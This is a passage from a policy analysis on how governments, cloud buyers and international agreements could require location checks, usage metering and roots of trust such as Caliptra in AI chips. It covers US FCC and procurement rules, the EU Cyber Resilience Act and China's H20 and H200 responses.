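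The FCC would find it harder to make every manufacturer add a location check. In its July 2026 order, the agency claimed broad powers under the Communications Act to regulate radio-emitting devices in the public interest and to regulate the "external effects" of equipment. Courts have allowed it to interpret the public interest as including national security. But the FCC was using these powers to exclude companies that other bodies had already found to be a risk. A rule about what an AI processor reports could fail in court as the broadcast flag did, so Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring the location check.

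The government could indirectly require a feature in foreign-produced AI servers by using the conditional approvals it already grants for foreign-made routers and drones. It could add all such servers to the FCC's Covered List and then approve only those with the feature. This seems plausible because the government has already listed power inverters, whose main job is not communication. Officials were worried about attackers disabling connected inverters remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

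This approach would have several weaknesses. The FCC would first need a security finding about the servers. The approvals also expire, and officials grant them for particular products or classes of product, so the required feature could vary. The condition would not apply to servers that count as American-made. Goel and colleagues note that the recent entries use domestic-content thresholds to decide what counts as foreign, so a server assembled in Texas with a processor from Taiwan could be a borderline case.

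The FCC has proposed requiring certification for every device in a listed category, including American-made ones. The proposal would subject all AI servers to an independent check if the government listed them. But the certification bodies could only check for features that another rule already required.

### The federal ban on certain Chinese chips

The US government could also use its power as a buyer. Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023 will stop federal agencies from buying electronic products and services that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban starts on 23 December 2027, five years after the act became law. Agencies won't have to remove equipment they already have.

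The ban covers any Huawei AI processor that SMIC made, but US agencies were unlikely to buy those. It will probably matter more to American server makers, because a server with Nvidia processors could break the rule if it contains a CXMT memory module or a YMTC storage chip. Suppliers have more to check as CXMT's share of the memory market grows.

Section 5949 excludes certain producers but doesn't require any feature in the chips that agencies may still buy. The government could instead put a feature requirement in its contracts, which would bind any vendor that wanted to sell to federal agencies, directly or through a cloud company. However, large cloud companies already run separate data centres for government work, so they could install the required chips there and use other chips everywhere else.

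### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers components sold separately, so it applies to processors as well as finished servers.

A manufacturer must meet the Act's requirements before it can put the CE mark on a product. The CE mark is the maker's declaration that the product complies with the EU rules that apply to it, and a product that needs the mark can't legally go on sale without it. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

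- ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings
- protect it against unauthorised access and tampering with its software
- provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time

The Act puts some chips in stricter categories:

| Category | Chips it names | How the maker shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, custom chips (ASICs) and reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) with security-related functions | Self-assessment if it fully applies recognised EU standards, otherwise an outside assessment |
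| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | Outside assessment |
| Critical | Secure elements, such as the chips in smartcards | Outside assessment, or an EU security certificate if the European Commission requires one |

A product belongs in one of these categories if its core function matches the category's description. An AI accelerator may contain a security block, but its core function is AI computation, so a vendor could argue that it belongs in the ordinary category and that self-assessment is enough.

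Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Products that reach the EU market before then are exempt from those duties unless they are substantially modified later. Companies that breach the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

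The Act applies equally to Nvidia, Huawei, FuriosaAI and the Dutch designer Axelera if they sell in the EU. Importers also have duties, so authorities can act against a company within their jurisdiction. The Act covers much less of the hardware that cloud companies design for their own use. If Google runs its own TPUs in a European data centre and sells only computing time, it probably isn't placing the chips on the market. The Act also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence.

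The EU's requirements protect a chip's owner from attackers but don't let a government check what the owner is doing. The two aims overlap a little, because a chip that can detect altered firmware is a better base for a location check. But the EU would need new legislation to require location checks or usage reporting.

If the EU required a hardware feature in AI chips, vendors might sell a separate version there, since the EU has a small share of AI computing. They would be more likely to use one design worldwide if the feature was cheap and other customers didn't object. A security block might meet both conditions, but a circuit that reports usage to European officials probably wouldn't.

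### China's objection to tracking

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chips it sold in China. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025).

Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that China's cyberspace regulator referred to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) said this apparently referred to the Chip Security Act. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information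 as its basis for summoning Nvidia.

The H20 episode shows how China might react to a real tracking requirement, although an unnamed expert's remark is weak evidence that the chip contained a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The tracking rule was only a bill in 2025, but if it became law, Chinese officials could cite the statute itself.

China now controls purchases of foreign AI chips one order at a time. Reports from 2026 describe these conditions for Nvidia's H200:

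- **Justification.** Companies have to say how many chips they need and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that the total might be under 200,000.
- **Use.** Companies may use the chips only to train models, and must run finished models on Chinese chips, according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*.
- **Approval.** China's economic planning agency reviews each server order, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each by August.
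- **Location.** The US government had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them must stay outside mainland China, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported.

Chinese officials discussed making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 order, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*.

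Nvidia briefly sold licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China. These sales totaled $2.4 billion in its third quarter. By November the company had stopped shipping the products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The purchase conditions limit who buys foreign chips and what they do with them, but they don't require the chips to have any specific feature. China reportedly wanted to protect its own chip industry and reduce security risks. The quotas and the proposed ratio fit the first goal better, so Nvidia couldn't open the market just by proving its chips had no backdoor.

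A feature that US law required could still close what remains of the Chinese market to Nvidia. If the United States allowed exports only of chips that can report their location, and China banned imports of those chips, no chip could satisfy both governments. Dell could leave the TPM out of the laptops it sold in China because US law didn't require one, but Nvidia couldn't leave out location reporting.

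The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would reduce the conflict by accepting audits instead of technical checks. But China might also refuse to let anyone inspect its data centres on behalf of the US government.

China's government is also the only one with direct power over Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and the other Chinese chip designers. It could require a feature in every AI chip sold in the country, as it once did for wireless security in phones, but a US demand is unlikely to persuade it to do so.

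### Caliptra and the root of trust

Buyers can't rely on a location check or a usage report unless they know that the chip and its firmware are genuine. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that provides evidence that they are. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched the project in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre hardware.

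A chip designer builds the Caliptra block into its processor, where it works roughly like this:

1. When the chip starts, the block runs code that is fixed in the silicon, so nobody can replace it with an update.
2. The code checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and computes the firmware's hash.
3. The block signs the hash with a key derived from a secret that is unique to the chip.
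4. A remote computer checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware.

This is similar to what a TPM does for a PC, but the circuit sits inside the processor and anyone can inspect the design. A vendor can also use it without a competitor's cooperation, which foreign companies needed to use China's wireless standard.

Caliptra could support features that find a chip's location or count its calculations, though it does neither itself. Ansari notes that one group of researchers recommends Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open design, as the basis for a processor that would monitor an AI chip.

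A company that backs Caliptra doesn't have to use it in every chip. Nvidia and Google have both developed their own roots of trust, so a buyer that wanted Caliptra would have to check each model or specify it in the contract.

### Could cloud companies insist on it?

A cloud company doesn't need a new law to set conditions for the chips it buys, but whether a vendor accepts them depends on who else wants its chips.

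Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company orders 100,000 chips and demands a feature that costs the vendor $300 a chip, or $30 million in total. If other customers would buy the chips at the same price without the feature, the vendor would lose nothing by refusing. If it could sell them only at a discount of $500 a chip, refusing would cost $50 million, so it would add the feature.

Nvidia can more easily refuse a buyer's terms because demand for its chips exceeds supply. Its largest customers have more influence, particularly if they act together, but they also compete with one another for its chips. Smaller vendors such as FuriosaAI have more reason to accept a large buyer's terms, since one big order could greatly increase their revenue.

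Joint demands would raise a competition problem like the one in the DVD case. Google and Amazon sell or rent out chips that compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia could complain if they agreed to boycott any chip without their preferred feature. They would face less legal risk if they supported an open standard and each decided separately whether to require it.

Cloud companies that design their own chips can put the feature in the specification. Google, for example, could tell Broadcom to include it in the next TPU. But a company that writes its own rule can also drop it or exempt an urgent project, as Microsoft made exceptions to its requirements for Windows. An AI developer that rents the chips could make proof of the feature a condition of its contract, although it too might prefer a chip that nobody can monitor.

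American cloud companies don't have this influence over Huawei, which sells mainly to Chinese customers. Chinese buyers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could put pressure on Huawei, but they need their government's approval to buy foreign chips instead.

### A shared international standard

Governments could avoid the conflict between American and Chinese rules by agreeing on one design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this might work. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

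Under the proposal, each powerful AI chip would have a second processor, the guarantee processor, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. It would let other countries verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour, such as how much computation a training run used. It could also enforce rules, for instance by preventing the chip from running without a licence. The system is "flexible" because governments could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

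An international body would approve the design, oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. It would also set the threshold for which chips need the guarantee processor. Consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt. Aarne and Petrie accept that any technical threshold would be imperfect and need renegotiating as technology changed.

A shared standard would let a vendor sell the same chip in every participating country. It would also remove the commercial advantage a vendor gets when only its rivals must add a feature. And a country might accept a monitoring system it helped design, even if it would reject one that only the United States controlled.

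### Why rivals might not trust the design

A government would worry that another country had hidden a backdoor in the chip. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They consider three ways to create a design that rivals could accept:

- **Review an existing design.** Experts from each country would examine something like Caliptra and demand a justification for every choice. This is the quickest method, but a subtle flaw could survive the review.
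- **Design a new one together.** It would be harder to slip in a flaw if every participant had to agree to each choice. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, since engineers have fewer ways to prove that a physical defence works.
- **Duplicate the parts.** Each side would supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock down if their outputs didn't match. The two sides could also put one enclosure inside another.

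Duplication would let each side rely on its own parts, but it would cost more. In Aarne and Petrie's example, security hardware rises from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, adding $500 to a $10,000 chip. Duplication could also create a new weakness, because if a mismatch shuts the chip down, one side might be able to disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A workable design would have to prevent that.

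Inspectors would also need to confirm that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest independent tests, staff from each side at every facility and a detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If each device has a probability *p* of selection and a factory slips in *n* compromised ones, the chance that inspectors examine at least one is:

**chance of selection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

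With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one compromised device is about 10 percent if there are 100 of them, 63 percent if there are 1,000 and 99 percent if there are 5,000. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a plan to build a large secret cluster, but it offers little protection against the theft of a powerful AI model, which might take only one compromised device.

Ansari argues that inspectors need only be able to detect tampering with a chip, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and inspections to detect the misuse of nuclear material. This is easier than making a chip nobody can tamper with, but it works only if countries allow inspections and respond to violations.

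### Time, old chips and politics

The features a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant metering, are the least developed. On the timetable Ansari cites, a project started in January 2027 would reach enough chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for that long. If more countries learn to make advanced chips, an agreement would need more participants and inspections.

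Data centres would still hold older chips without the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie want governments to register these chips so that nobody could secretly gather enough of them to train a powerful model. A country that already had a large stock would have the most to gain from leaving some of it off the register.

Relations between the United States and China are a poor starting point for binding chip vendors. In November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced its new limits on remote access to AI chips, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has little reason to accept monitoring hardware in return for chips that the United States may stop selling or that Chinese officials don't want companies to rely on.

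China and the United States would each have a stronger reason to agree if they wanted proof of what the other was doing with its chips. China would then accept checks on Huawei's chips in exchange for checks on Nvidia's and Google's, including those in American data centres. The United States would have to accept a condition on its own chips at home, which the Chip Security Act avoids imposing.
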